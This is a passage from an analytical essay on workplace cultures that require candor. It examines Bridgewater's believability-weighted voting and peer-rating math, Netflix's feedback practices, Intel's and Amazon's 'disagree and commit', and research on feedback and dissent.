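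On his website, Principles, Dalio describes how meetings vote. The app shows each person's vote, the ordinary average and the believability-weighted result. If the two results agree, the group usually moves on. If they conflict, people try again to resolve the disagreement, and if that fails, the weighted result normally wins. In some kinds of decision, the "Responsible Party", the person who answers for the outcome, can overrule the weighted vote, while in others the vote overrules that person. In *Use believability weighting as a tool rather than a substitute*, another page on the same site, Dalio describes weighted votes only as a challenge to the responsible person, who may ignore them "at their peril". The two pages therefore differ on whether a weighted vote can ever overrule the responsible person.

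Dalio also writes that in forty years he never went against the believability-weighted decision. For much of that time the firm had no app to calculate the weighted result, so he must partly mean his own sense of which colleagues were worth listening to.

In his talk, he showed a vote in which the majority favored one answer and the weighted result was completely different. He didn't say which answer turned out to be right.

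### How much a vote should count

There is a sound version of believability weighting. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to weight votes on a yes-or-no question when each voter is right with a known probability *p*. Each vote should get the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the side with the larger total should win.

To see why, suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A voter with accuracy *p* says yes with probability *p* if the answer is yes, and with probability 1 − *p* if it is no. Her yes therefore multiplies the odds in favor of yes by *p*/(1 − *p*). If the voters are independent, we can combine their votes by multiplying these factors. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a weighted vote.

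A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because her vote is no better than a coin toss. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a voter who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, because the group can treat her vote as evidence for the opposite choice.

Suppose a meeting has one voter with an accuracy score of 0.9 and five with scores of 0.6. Her vote gets a weight of 2.20 and each of the others gets 0.41. If all five oppose her, their total is 2.03, so she wins. If she really is right 90% of the time, her view is only slightly the better bet, with a 54% chance that she is right and the five are wrong.

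If colleagues have overrated her and her true accuracy is 0.7, her weight should be 0.85, enough to outvote two of the others but not three. If the firm still gives her a weight of 2.20, she overrules all five whenever they all disagree with her, and in those cases she is wrong about three times in four.

The table below shows how often this group of six would choose correctly over many votes, tossing a coin to break ties.

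| True accuracy of the top-rated voter | Equal votes | Weights that assume 0.9 | Weights that use her true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 70% | 74% |

Weighted voting does much better than equal voting when the scores are accurate. When one person's score is inflated, it does slightly worse, because the firm is in effect letting that person decide and ignoring the other five. So to justify weighted voting, a company has to know roughly how much more some people know than others, not just that they know more.

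Independence matters just as much. If the five colleagues all copied their opinion from the same memo, their combined weight should be 0.41, not 2.03. Votes also aren't independent when the voters want to please the boss. In the Rational Reminder interview, Copeland described a debate at Bridgewater between Dalio and the historian Niall Ferguson, who doubted that anyone could model history the way Dalio did. According to Copeland, Dalio shouted at Ferguson in front of the firm and, after Ferguson left, asked the employees who had been right. Everyone voted for Dalio. If they had formed their opinions independently, a unanimous vote would have been very strong evidence. But Dalio probably learned little from the result that he couldn't have guessed beforehand, and reweighting the votes wouldn't have helped, because nobody voted against him.

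A score out of 10 is also not a probability. A firm might weight votes in proportion to scores, giving someone with a 9 one and a half times the weight of someone with a 6. But if those scores meant that the two people were right 90% and 60% of the time, the first should get more than five times the weight. Without Bridgewater's formula, we can't tell whether the firm gave its highest-rated employees too much influence or too little.

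### Scores that depend on other scores

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that Nitzan and Paroush's rule assumes the group knows each voter's accuracy, and studies the more realistic case in which the group has to estimate it. Bridgewater's estimates came partly from colleagues, whose own judgment might be poor.

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a simple model of that problem. If a judge has competence *q* and an expert has accuracy *p*, the judge will on average see the expert's accuracy as

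$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time to a judge with a competence of 0.9, but only 58% of the time to a judge with a competence of 0.6. To a judge who is guessing, every expert appears to be right 50% of the time. Poor judges are therefore worse at telling good experts from bad ones, which is an argument for Bridgewater's practice of giving some raters more weight.

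The firm then needs to know who the good judges are. If it identifies them by the ratings they receive, the scores become circular, because each person's believability depends on ratings from colleagues whose own believability was decided the same way.

That can favor a founder. Suppose five of a company's ten employees, including the founder, like the founder's way of reasoning, and the other five don't. Everyone gives an 8 to people on their own side, including themselves, and a 4 to people on the other. If all ratings count equally, everyone averages 6.

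If the founder's ratings count triple, his side's score rises to 6.3 and the other side's falls to 5.7. If the firm also weights each rater by their new score and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing, the gap widens to about 6.5 against 5.5. The founder's side will then win any weighted vote on which the ten split evenly, though nobody has checked whether either side's forecasts came true. The scores would also stabilize if people had picked their ratings at random, so their stability is not evidence that they are accurate.

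The way people rate each other can strengthen the loop, independently of the software. Copeland writes in *The Fund* that Bridgewater employees tended to rate a colleague close to his existing average, so someone with a 7 on a trait mostly received new marks between 6 and 8. A person who gave a low mark risked getting one back. But when Dalio gave a low mark, others followed with similar ones. If that is right, the system treated agreement among ratings as confirmation, even though many of them repeated the same opinion.

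The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had seen something similar at another hedge fund, D.E. Shaw, where members of her group rated each other's investment ideas. She wrote in Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio Has an Unbelievable Algorithm* (2017) that ideas from powerful men, including former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, got higher marks. Some of Summers's ideas may have been better, but a firm can't determine whether high marks reflect power or quality by collecting more ratings from the same people.

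O'Neil was responding to a Wall Street Journal report that a senior Bridgewater executive and a female subordinate had given conflicting accounts of a relationship between them. Citing people familiar with the matter, the Journal reported that Dalio gave more weight to the executive's account because of his high believability score. That score had nothing to do with who was telling the truth about a private relationship.

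Weighting also gives people whose votes count for little less reason to speak, because their objections are less likely to change the decision. Prince told Business Insider that people should assess their own believability at all times and use it to regulate how much they take part in a discussion. That is sensible advice for a beginner who talks too much, but Bridgewater also tells her she has no right to keep a criticism to herself. It's unclear which instruction she should follow when she thinks a highly rated colleague has made a mistake.

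A firm can avoid this circularity by basing the weights on outcomes. It asks people to write down their predictions, waits for the results and counts how often each person was right, so the weights don't depend on whether colleagues like someone or admire how she argues. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses Nitzan and Paroush's weights to combine experts in machine learning, where *p* is the probability that an expert predicts correctly.

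Dalio partly agrees. On Principles he defines believable people as those who have repeatedly succeeded at the thing in question and can logically explain the causes and effects behind their conclusions. A firm can check the first condition against a track record. The second mostly depends on whether an explanation persuades colleagues, so the circularity returns. He also writes that the criteria must be objective and that everybody must trust them.

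Outcome records can also mislead when they are short. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least 9 of her first 10 predictions right, and a firm that used her raw record would give her the inflated weight from the earlier example. A common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to everyone's record. A record of 9 out of 10 then becomes 10 out of 12, and the weight drops from 2.20 to 1.61. It drops further if her later predictions are less accurate.

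Markets are also hard to predict. According to FA Magazine, 35% to 40% of Bridgewater's wagers didn't pay off. If its best people were right 65% of the time and others 60%, the best should get a weight of 0.62 and the others 0.41, so one of the best could outvote one of the others but not two. For investment decisions, at least, the right weights may be much closer to equal than the phrase "believability weighting" suggests.

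Many decisions never produce a clear result. A company that rejects a job candidate, for example, doesn't find out how she would have done. Peer ratings may be the best evidence available in such cases, but a firm could still test them by taking old votes whose answers are now known and checking whether the weighted results were right more often than ordinary majorities. Copeland writes that the consultant who worked on Bridgewater's ratings complained to friends that nobody had independently tested the tool.

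### The dispute over Dalio's score

Copeland's most serious claim about the system is that Bridgewater rigged it in Dalio's favor. Business Insider's *Bridgewater rigged its famous 'believability weighting' system after founder Ray Dalio complained* (2023) gives both his account and the firm's.

In Copeland's account, Dalio asked the consultant, who joined in 2009, to rank employees by a single measure of believability that combined all the categories. The consultant objected that this was like averaging a person's shoe size, her temperature and the time of day. Dalio replied that "believability cascades", apparently meaning that it flows down from more believable people to less believable ones. When an early version ranked two employees above Dalio, one in investment research and one in IT, Dalio asked the consultant why believability wasn't cascading. The consultant had someone program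 a new rule that made Dalio the baseline in nearly all important categories, so that low ratings from others could no longer lower his score.

Bridgewater's lawyers rejected this in letters to Copeland's publisher. They wrote that each category had its own believability score and that no single score averaged them. They said the system gave neither Dalio nor anyone else "any special privileges or powers" and used the same data and processes to rate him as other employees, who could always review those processes for fairness. They added that Copeland had exaggerated the consultant's role and that Dalio never overruled a rating. A lawyer for Dalio said there was no believability baseline.

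Copeland later said in the Rational Reminder interview that Bridgewater doesn't deny rigging the system, but the lawyers' letters deny it in some detail. He also said that several people involved in the technology had confirmed his account. Someone with access to the old software could presumably settle whether the system was rigged quickly, but Bridgewater hasn't published the software.

If Copeland is right, the firm misled its staff about a system that affected their careers. Even if the lawyers are right, Dalio's opinion could have become the standard. In the example with ten employees, he needed only some extra weight at the start, and a founder with a long record of success would get that from almost any reasonable method. The company told FA Magazine in 2017 that Dalio was among the most believable people there, but that other believable employees could together overrule him. Former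 employees told the magazine that everyone had to conform to his way. Both accounts could be true, because employees who were allowed to outvote the founder may have been unwilling to try.

Jen's 3 is real evidence on the other side. A recent graduate criticized Dalio, the head of the firm, by name in front of colleagues, and he shared it publicly with apparent pleasure. Few chief executives would do that. But Dalio chose the example himself, and a low mark for his manner in a discussion was a much smaller threat to him than a system that ranked someone else's judgment above his own.

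### Automating the manager

Bridgewater had already turned many of its investment rules into computer programs, and Dalio wanted to do the same for management. David Ferrucci joined the firm in 2012 and guided much of this work. He had led the IBM team that built Watson, the computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Fortune (2016), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, described a project with several names, including "The Book of the Future" and the Principles Operating System. It would take in peer reviews and employee test results, assign people to tasks, and give them detailed instructions, including on how to manage their time. It would also guide hiring, firing and promotion.

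By 2017 the firm had several working apps besides the Dot Collector. According to FA Magazine, the Combinator used dots to help choose people for jobs, the Dispute Resolver guided two people through a disagreement using Dalio's principles, and the Coach offered advice based on those principles. The Pain Button helped employees understand why they felt embarrassed or confused. Bridgewater said its programs could automate about three-quarters of its management decisions within five years.

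This plan made errors in the ratings more harmful. A manager who reads a baseball card can remember that two of the raters dislike its owner. A program that assigns work from the same card will repeat their mistake wherever it uses the score, unless someone has given it that information. Its assignments also affect later evidence, because an employee with a low creativity score may never get the creative work that would prove the score wrong.

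In 2016 Dalio hired Jon Rubinstein, who had helped create the iPod at Apple, as co-chief executive. Copeland quotes a letter in which Bridgewater told clients that technology was central to the firm and that it planned to extend its "systemized decision-making" from investing to management. He writes that Rubinstein wanted to start quietly, but that Dalio had the firm's public relations team leak the letter to reporters.

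Rubinstein left after about ten months. People at the company told FA Magazine that he was clearly struggling to adapt within four months, although he had watched hours of meetings and shadowed senior executives before he joined. Rubinstein declined to comment. These insiders were blaming him for not adapting to their own firm's culture, but their account does suggest that even a long preview of the culture is a poor guide to what working in it is like.

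Copeland put the cost of the technology at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the Rational Reminder interview in early 2024, he said that a few other companies had run small trials but none had adopted the technology at scale, and that Bridgewater itself had dropped much of it. Bridgewater published a general denial of his book that doesn't mention the software or its cost. Dalio dismissed the book as an inaccurate tabloid work for people who like gossip.

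The apps could have worked well inside Bridgewater even if they failed to sell elsewhere, because other companies had no code of conduct with a few hundred rules for a Dispute Resolver to apply, and few would have wanted to write one. If Copeland is right that Bridgewater itself gave up much of the system, that is stronger evidence that it worked badly, because Bridgewater had the code, years of ratings and a staff who had agreed to live with both.

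### Coinbase's trial

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was one of the companies that tried the Dot Collector. Its human resources and IT teams began using a version in the first quarter of 2022, according to Business Insider (2022), citing a report by the technology news site The Information. Employees rated their colleagues and managers after meetings and other interactions.

*Coinbase reportedly wants staff to rate each other using an app* (Gordon, 2022) describes a version much simpler than Bridgewater's. Employees gave a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a neutral mark on ten company values, and they could see only their own ratings. Raters therefore couldn't look up and copy what others had said about a colleague, but nobody outside management could check whether the ratings were fair.

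The choice of values may have mattered more than the software. One of the ten was "positive energy". An engineer who interrupts a cheerful meeting to say that the launch plan won't work could easily get a thumbs down for that, even if she is right. At Bridgewater, the same remark might have earned her a high mark for being willing to touch the nerve. The app makes it easy to reward whatever is on its list, so a company that lists cheerfulness will probably hear fewer objections. Bridgewater's list had side effects too. A former intern told Fortune (2024) that people kept their points short for fear of a negative dot.

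Coinbase doesn't appear to have announced the trial's results or a wider rollout. Copeland said that no outside company adopted the system at scale, which suggests that the trial went no further, though he didn't name Coinbase. Other companies have taken up parts of the idea. Zoom added the Dot Collector to its video calls in 2021, and Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had introduced their own software for instant feedback by 2017. A company that uses such tools only for feedback avoids the worst of the circular scoring, because a careless thumbs down may hurt a colleague's feelings but doesn't reduce the weight of her vote.

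## Feedback as a duty at Netflix and elsewhere

Netflix expects its employees to criticize one another about as freely as Bridgewater did, but it doesn't turn this criticism into scores that decide whose vote counts. It relies more on etiquette and on a few set occasions for speaking up.

The fullest account of Netflix's rules is *No Rules Rules* (2020), by Hastings and Erin Meyer, who teaches at the business school INSEAD. Meyer was initially a critic. She loved the Netflix culture deck for its honesty but "loathed it for its content", because she thought that threatening hardworking people with dismissal would destroy psychological safety and that constant honesty would ruin relationships. She then interviewed more than 200 current and former employees. Netflix generally disapproves of anonymity, but Meyer insisted on offering it to them, and some accepted. After the interviews, she thought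 much better of the system. Her change of mind is some evidence in its favor, though Hastings recruited her to write the book with him and Netflix owns the copyright.

### How to criticize a colleague

Netflix hardened its duty to speak after a failure in 2011, when Hastings decided to split off the DVD-by-mail business under the name Qwikster. The company lost millions of subscribers and its share price fell by 75%. Hastings learned afterwards that many key employees had expected trouble but hadn't felt comfortable telling him. Condorsay's *Farming for dissent*, a newsletter from a company that sells decision-making software, quotes the rule he drew from this: it is "disloyal to Netflix" to disagree with an idea and not express the disagreement. In most companies, people who object are the ones who risk seeming disloyal, so this was a real reversal. (People also tend to remember having foreseen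 a disaster once it has happened, so there may have been fewer silent doubters than Hastings came to believe.)

The book has four guidelines for feedback, two for the critic and two for the recipient. White Rabbit, an organization that has borrowed them, summarizes them in its guide *Say What You Really Think (with Positive Intent)*. The critic must aim to help and must suggest something the other person can do differently. The recipient must show appreciation but doesn't have to act on the advice. People who follow these guidelines may give feedback anytime and anywhere. In the guide's example, Bianca tells her colleague Rose how to rescue a discussion that is going badly. Rose thanks her and changes her approach, and the mood in the room improves.

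The guidelines for the recipient make criticism less risky for the critic, because Rose can't sulk in public and doesn't have to treat the advice as an order. They work best between equals. If the critic is Rose's manager, who also applies the keeper test to her, discarding the advice would be risky for her.

Requiring feedback to include a suggestion also has a drawback. An employee who takes the guideline literally will criticize only faults she already knows how to fix, many of them small. She might say "You're talking too fast" but not "Something is wrong with these numbers and I don't know what," which is harder to act on but may matter far more.

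### Reviews at a desk and at dinner

Once a year, Netflix employees review one another in software called 360. According to Business Insider's *At some Netflix team dinners, employees go around the table*, they could review anyone in the company, including Hastings when he was chief executive, and some executives shared their own results with their teams. Reviewers sign what they write, which lets recipients ask what a critic meant and probably discourages spite. But managers can also see which subordinates criticized them, so criticizing a superior remains as risky as before.

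According to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a digest of the book, the live 360 developed from these reviews after Hastings noticed that people had useful conversations once they had read their written feedback. He then had teams hold the conversations directly. A manager and her team meet for several hours, often over a meal, and take turns hearing praise and criticism from everyone else.

In a team of eight, each person hears from seven others, so a three-hour dinner would allow about three minutes for each of the 56 pieces of feedback. That is long enough to describe a habit and give an example, but probably too short to settle whether a colleague's project is based on a mistake.

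The live 360 makes a duty to speak much easier to enforce, because everyone at the table notices if an employee has nothing to say when her turn comes. For the same reason, she has to comment even if she has no real feedback to give. Brandon Welch, a former talent executive at Netflix, called the sessions "intense and awkward". Netflix said that parts of the Wall Street Journal investigation that quoted him did not match most employees' experience.

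Sunshining applies the duty to employees' own mistakes, which they announce so that their colleagues can learn from them. In theory this makes mistakes easier to admit, because everyone has heard others do it. A 2018 case shows the limits of this. The Wall Street Journal's *At Netflix, Radical Transparency and Blunt Firings Unsettle the Ranks* (2018) reported that Netflix's communications chief, Jonathan Friedland, sunshined his use of a racial slur at work, hoping the matter would pass. Staff grew angrier instead, and Hastings fired him. Hastings later apologized at a company retreat for taking several months to act.

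Employees have to guess which mistakes are safe to admit, even if few people would argue that an apology should have saved Friedland's job. Sunshining therefore invites employees to put on a show of candor, because the sensible choice is to admit a modest business error, preferably one they have already fixed.

### A memo with 1,500 comments

Netflix calls collecting objections before a decision "farming for dissent." An employee with a proposal shares a memo and invites dozens of colleagues to comment in the margins, where everyone can read the comments. Some employees also circulate a spreadsheet in which colleagues rate the idea from −10 to +10 and explain their ratings.

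Numerical ratings can reveal a strong objection that a show of hands would hide. Suppose nine people rate a plan at +4 and one rates it at −10. The average is +2.6, but the person proposing the plan should read the tenth person's explanation first. Under Bridgewater's believability weighting, the dissenter's influence would depend on her own believability scores. At Netflix, the ratings are only advice to the "informed captain", the employee responsible for the decision. Netflix also gives some opinions more weight than others, but by profession. The opinions of people who work in television count for more than those of engineers on creative questions, and engineers' opinions count for more on technical ones.

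However, visible comments aren't independent. The fifth commenter has read the first four, so her agreement is weaker evidence for the captain than it seems. Collecting everyone's ratings before showing anyone the results would fix most of this.

The best-documented case of farming for dissent is Netflix's 2024 culture memo, which was drafted in a shared Google document that any employee could comment on. According to a press account reproduced in *Nefario Darkus's Journal*, Netflix vetted the memo for eight months, then released it internally on May 8. It was five pages long, half the length of the 2022 version. Netflix says that the whole project took 12 months and drew more than 1,500 comments, and that the final text reflects many of them.

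This is a lot of comments for a company document, but even if each came from a different person, only about one in nine employees commented. The others may have been content with the draft, busy, or unwilling to disagree with the head of talent in front of the entire company, and the number of comments doesn't show how many people were in each group. Netflix concedes in the memo that asking everyone is impractical for most decisions. When it announced the memo, it gave no example of a comment that changed the text or of one it rejected.

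There is better evidence that dissent can change the boss's plans at Netflix. Hastings wanted all employees to see one another's salaries, and had already opened them to vice presidents and directors. As Meyer recalls in Marker's *How Netflix Exported Its Unusual Corporate Culture Across the Globe* (2021), this caused so much turmoil that he put the next step to a vote of the top 10% of employees. They rejected it overwhelmingly, and he gave way.

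Farming for dissent can also help an employee who wants to do something unusual. She doesn't need everyone's consent, though she can't claim later that nobody warned her. Brandon Riegg, a Netflix executive, persuaded his bosses to release the reality show *Rhythm + Flow* in batches of episodes, against the company's usual practice. He says they were willing to try the idea once he had gathered the objections and still believed in it. Netflix later used batches for *Bridgerton* and *Stranger Things*.

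### Tokyo, São Paulo and Los Angeles

In January 2016 Netflix launched in 130 countries on a single day. When Hastings asked Meyer what to change in the company's culture as it expanded abroad, she told him that Californian candor would create an abrasive workplace in cities like Tokyo, Singapore and São Paulo. He replied that candor was too important to give up and asked for other advice. She suggested building closer relationships, so that criticism would come from someone the recipient knew and trusted. Netflix had been running 30-minute meetings in which everyone went straight to business. Hastings saw no good reason for this and agreed to change it.

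Netflix then kept the duty to give feedback but changed the setting. Meyer told Marker that employees in the Tokyo or São Paulo offices were never going to stop a colleague in the hallway to criticize his presentation. Regular feedback meetings and 360 dinners worked well there, because people could prepare and knew everyone expected them to comment. The book adds a guideline to adapt one's delivery and reactions to the local culture.

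It's a little surprising that the more formal and apparently more frightening practice worked better abroad. This is probably because an employee in Tokyo who receives unprompted criticism assumes something must be badly wrong, whereas one criticized at a scheduled dinner knows only that it was his colleague's turn. Scheduling makes criticism less insulting, but it may also make it less informative, since the recipient can no longer judge how serious a fault is from the fact that someone chose to mention it.

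Meyer also found differences within the United States, where people in the Los Angeles media business were less comfortable with candor than people in technology. Some managers in São Paulo had taken the slogan "We are a team, not a family" to mean that colleagues shouldn't have lunch or coffee together, which would have removed the relationships that were supposed to make the criticism bearable. Meyer's evidence comes from her interviews and her own work for Netflix, and she doesn't give figures on how much feedback employees in each office actually gave.

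### Intel and Amazon

Intel had a duty to object before Netflix did. Under Andy Grove, the chipmaker practised what it called constructive confrontation. Employees took a problem straight to the person responsible for it, whatever that person's rank, and attacked the problem, not the person. Intel taught the method to new employees in a class. Grove also demanded that people commit fully to the meeting's decision once the argument was over.

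The phrase "disagree and commit" has an uncertain origin. Some people credit Grove, and others credit Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems, who used a version of it in the 1980s or early 1990s. Amazon added "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit" to its leadership principles around 2010. Its leaders are "obligated to respectfully challenge decisions when they disagree", even when this is uncomfortable or exhausting, and must then commit wholly to the outcome. In his 2016 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos gave the example of telling an Amazon Studios team that he doubted a proposed series was worth making. The team still wanted to go ahead, and he wrote back that he disagreed and committed.

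In that story the boss gives way, so he lost little by committing and gave his staff real freedom. An employee who disagrees with Bezos would have to carry out his decision anyway, so the principle gives her only an approved chance to object.

The principle is also vague about what happens after the decision. If an engineer finds a flaw in the plan a month later, she is bringing new information, but a tired manager may hear her as reopening an argument she lost. A company that uses the principle should decide beforehand what kind of evidence is enough to reopen a question.

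The Amazon and Intel rules do have an important advantage over Netflix's live 360, though. They apply when an employee disagrees with a decision or sees a problem, so someone who has no objection can stay silent without failing in her duty, and nobody expects her to criticize a colleague.

### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback often helps the people who get it, as companies that require it generally assume, but it can also lower their performance. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 results, covering 23,663 observations, from experiments that gave some people information about their performance. The average effect was an improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. In more than a third of the cases, though,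 feedback lowered performance.

If the results followed a bell curve around 0.41, with just over a third of them below zero, their standard deviation was about 1. The variation between uses of feedback was therefore more than twice the average benefit. Sampling error couldn't explain the negative results. Harsh content couldn't explain them either, because Kluger and DeNisi found no difference, on average, between the effects of telling people about their failures and telling them about their successes.

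Their explanation is that feedback helps when it directs people's attention to the task and how to do it better, and helps less as it draws their attention to themselves. "The third chart uses last year's figures" keeps a person thinking about the chart, while "You're careless" makes her think about what her colleagues believe she is like. Netflix's guideline that feedback should be actionable fits this theory well. A dinner at which seven people take turns assessing a colleague in front of an audience fits it badly, unless they are very disciplined about what they say.

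A later review by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa) cites much larger average effects in education, 0.73 across 23 meta-analyses, but still warns that effects vary widely and that feedback sometimes does harm. A newer meta-analysis covered 96 workplace uses of feedback, from 71 articles published between 1998 and 2018. Researchers in its field regard feedback as an effective way to raise and maintain performance, but they mostly study specific behaviors that an observer can count, such as whether workers follow a safety procedure. Feedback on such behaviors is very different from telling a colleague that he dominates meetings.

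The closest research to Netflix's reviews concerns 360 feedback in ordinary companies. James Smither, Manuel London and Richard Reilly (2005) combined 24 studies that tracked people after they received such reviews. Later ratings from bosses and subordinates rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, and ratings from peers by about 0.05. An improvement of 0.05 would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Smither, London and Reilly concluded that companies shouldn't expect large, widespread improvement, and that some recipients were much more likely to benefit than others.

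Baldwin (2012) followed 5,128 people through four rounds of reviews over three years and found even weaker gains overall. Novices and people who had started with poor ratings improved most. Some of that improvement is probably not real, because people whose first scores were unusually low through bad luck tend to score higher the next time. But if the pattern is real, it suggests that feedback would help less at Netflix, which tries to employ neither novices nor weak performers. Hastings and Meyer, however, argue that talented people have an enormous amount to learn from one another.

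These studies are an imperfect guide to Netflix. Most companies keep 360 reviews anonymous, and the studies measure improvement by ratings rather than by quality of work. An employee could become more useful by objecting more often and still see her ratings fall.

### Real and assigned dissenters

Criticism can also help a group by improving a decision, even if it does nothing for the person criticized. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether criticism still has this benefit when someone has asked the critic for it. She describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

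In the first, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favored a low amount. Nemeth scripted the messages they saw from the others to hold the arguments constant. In some groups, a dissenter argued for high compensation because she believed in it. In others, she sent the same messages, but the participants knew the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

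Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a real dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in favor of the position they already held, so the exercise had made them surer of it.

The second experiment (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) bears more directly on mandated candor. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant listed as many solutions as possible. This time the real dissenter was compared with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose own opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. The last kind sincerely believed what she argued and used the same words as the real dissenter. The only difference was that someone had asked her to argue it. Even so, only the real dissenter led people to produce more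 and better solutions. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate had a significant effect.

Nemeth suggests that people listen differently to someone playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change her mind, and that they don't see her criticism as courageous. If so, a duty to criticize could weaken sincere criticism as well as encourage the insincere kind, because colleagues can't tell whether an employee is objecting because she is worried or because she is expected to.

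The comparison is inexact because a devil's advocate is told which side to take, while Netflix asks people for their own opinions. An employee who enters a −10 on a spreadsheet when she could have entered a +3 is still choosing to dissent. The live 360, in which everyone has to offer feedback, is closer to the experiment.

Other researchers have found more use for assigned critics. Roberto (2012), working with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon, gave groups a murder mystery in which members tend not to share clues that only they hold. Groups with a devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. But the devil's advocate questioned assumptions and encouraged the others to think differently, which is a good way to bring out missing clues, and the study didn't include groups with a sincere critic for comparison.

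In studies that tested both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate, real disagreement has generally mattered more. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups were less prone to look only for information that supported their favorite option when a member actually preferred another one than when a member played devil's advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing course of action. They did so less when members already disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore help a group use disagreement it already has.

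For a company, this favors a narrow duty over a broad one. Requiring employees to speak up when they think something is wrong draws out disagreement they already have. Requiring everyone to criticize someone tonight will produce more criticism, but the extra will come from people who had nothing they wanted to say, and it will make the criticism people mean harder to recognize.

### The reply from skill and habit

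Defenders can answer that these experiments put strangers together for an hour, while Netflix employees practise for years. Netflix compares feedback to brushing one's teeth, and Hastings and Meyer write that talented people who develop a "feedback habit" improve and become accountable to one another, which lets the company drop other controls. On this view, live 360s may well harm a person's work at first but may stop doing so with practice.

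The best experimental support for this comes from Nemeth herself. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues asked 52 groups in California and 39 in Paris to spend 20 minutes thinking of ways to reduce traffic congestion. Some groups had the usual brainstorming rule against criticism, others were told to "debate and even criticize each other's ideas", and the rest got no special instructions. In both countries, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups with no instructions. They also produced at least as many as the brainstorming groups, and slightly more when the researchers combined both countries and included ideas people wrote down afterwards.

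Nemeth and her colleagues suggest that criticism is less personal when everyone has been told to criticize, so nobody needs to take offense. This is the defenders' main argument, and here the effect appeared within 20 minutes. But the participants were mostly female students with nothing at stake, the researchers counted ideas without judging their quality, and nobody penalized students who didn't criticize. The experiment therefore supports encouraging criticism more than requiring it. The Californians told to debate also reported more unexpressed ideas than those given no instructions. They may have had more ideas overall, but the instruction clearly didn't get them to express every idea.

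There is little evidence on the effects of long practice. Baldwin's employees gained little from four rounds of reviews, which doesn't support the defenders' case, but four rounds in three years are too few to make feedback a habit. A fair test would compare similar teams whose members had given each other frequent feedback for different lengths of time, and would have to track the people who left.

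Hastings and Meyer's other answer is that companies should build up "talent density", the amount of talent per employee, before increasing candor. They warn that trying parts of the system in isolation can be risky. Netflix increased its talent density by accident in 2001, when a shortage of money forced it to cut its staff from 120 to 80. Hastings recalls that a few employees were exceptionally gifted but also "complainers or pessimists", and that he decided most of them would have to leave. Some were no doubt exhausting to work with, but a company that dismisses its pessimists and then asks everyone else to farm for dissent has lost some of the people who would have objected without being asked. In Nemeth's experiments, only unprompted objections led people to better solutions.

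## Hiring, firing, pay and secrecy contracts

A company that requires criticism can hire people who don't mind it and fire those who fail to give it. Bridgewater and Netflix did both. At Bridgewater, people who disliked the culture tended to leave soon after joining. At Netflix, managers kept asking whether each employee deserved to stay.

### How Bridgewater chose recruits

An anonymous candidate on Glassdoor, a site where people review employers, described personality tests and required reading by Dalio, followed by a day of meetings with four to ten people. The interviewers recorded everything and gave frank feedback after each conversation. Candidates also debated current events and watched films about the company's culture over lunch. This process tests fairly directly whether candidates can take criticism, because they must keep interviewing after hearing what they did wrong.

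In his earlier principles, reproduced on GitBook, Dalio told recruiters to ask for a candidate's past reviews and to let candidates hear the firm's tapes. David McCormick, then co-chief executive, told Financial Advisor that the firm was trying harder to show applicants its "hard conversations". He compared the firm's appeal to that of Navy SEAL advertisements, which look exciting until you are treading freezing water at 3 a.m.

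Dave Kline has given the most detailed recent account of the screening. He was head of executive recruiting at Bridgewater and, according to Kline, in *How To Avoid Bad Hires and Discover Hidden Talent*, conducted thousands of interviews. Royle (2026), in *Bridgewater Associates ex-recruitment boss reveals the secret 'unpopularity' interview test*, reports five tests he used. In the "(Un)popularity Contest", he asked what safe thing the candidate had given up for something risky. He wanted people who had "survived feeling alone before". His other tests asked whether candidates had:

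- taken a contrarian position that later proved correct
- endured something that would have made most people quit
- got past an obstacle without a budget or permission
- studied something deeply when nobody was pushing them to

These tests are meant to find people who will hold an unpopular opinion, which a duty to speak requires, but none of them checks whether a candidate can take criticism. Someone who was once right when everyone else was wrong may have learned to ignore other people. The first test also favors people who could afford to give up a safe job. Kline left Bridgewater in 2020 and now coaches executives, so his list may make the interviews seem more orderly than they were.

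"A recruiting process can only take you so far," Dalio said at a conference covered in Chief Investment Officer's *Dalio*. Figures for how many recruits left early vary. In a January 2017 post, reproduced in MacroVoices' *The Fake and Distorted News Epidemic and Bridgewater's Recent Experience*, he put the leaving rate at 21% in the first year, 10% in the second, and 6%, 4% and 3% in the next three. If each rate applies to the people still there, about 25% had left after 18 months and 29% after two years. His 2019 figure, reported by Business Insider, was slightly higher, at 30% within 18 months. Chief Investment Officer's headline figure, a third gone in less than a year, is much higher, and the article gives no source for it. The firm may have been losing more people at that time, or someone may have misreported a two-year figure as a one-year figure.

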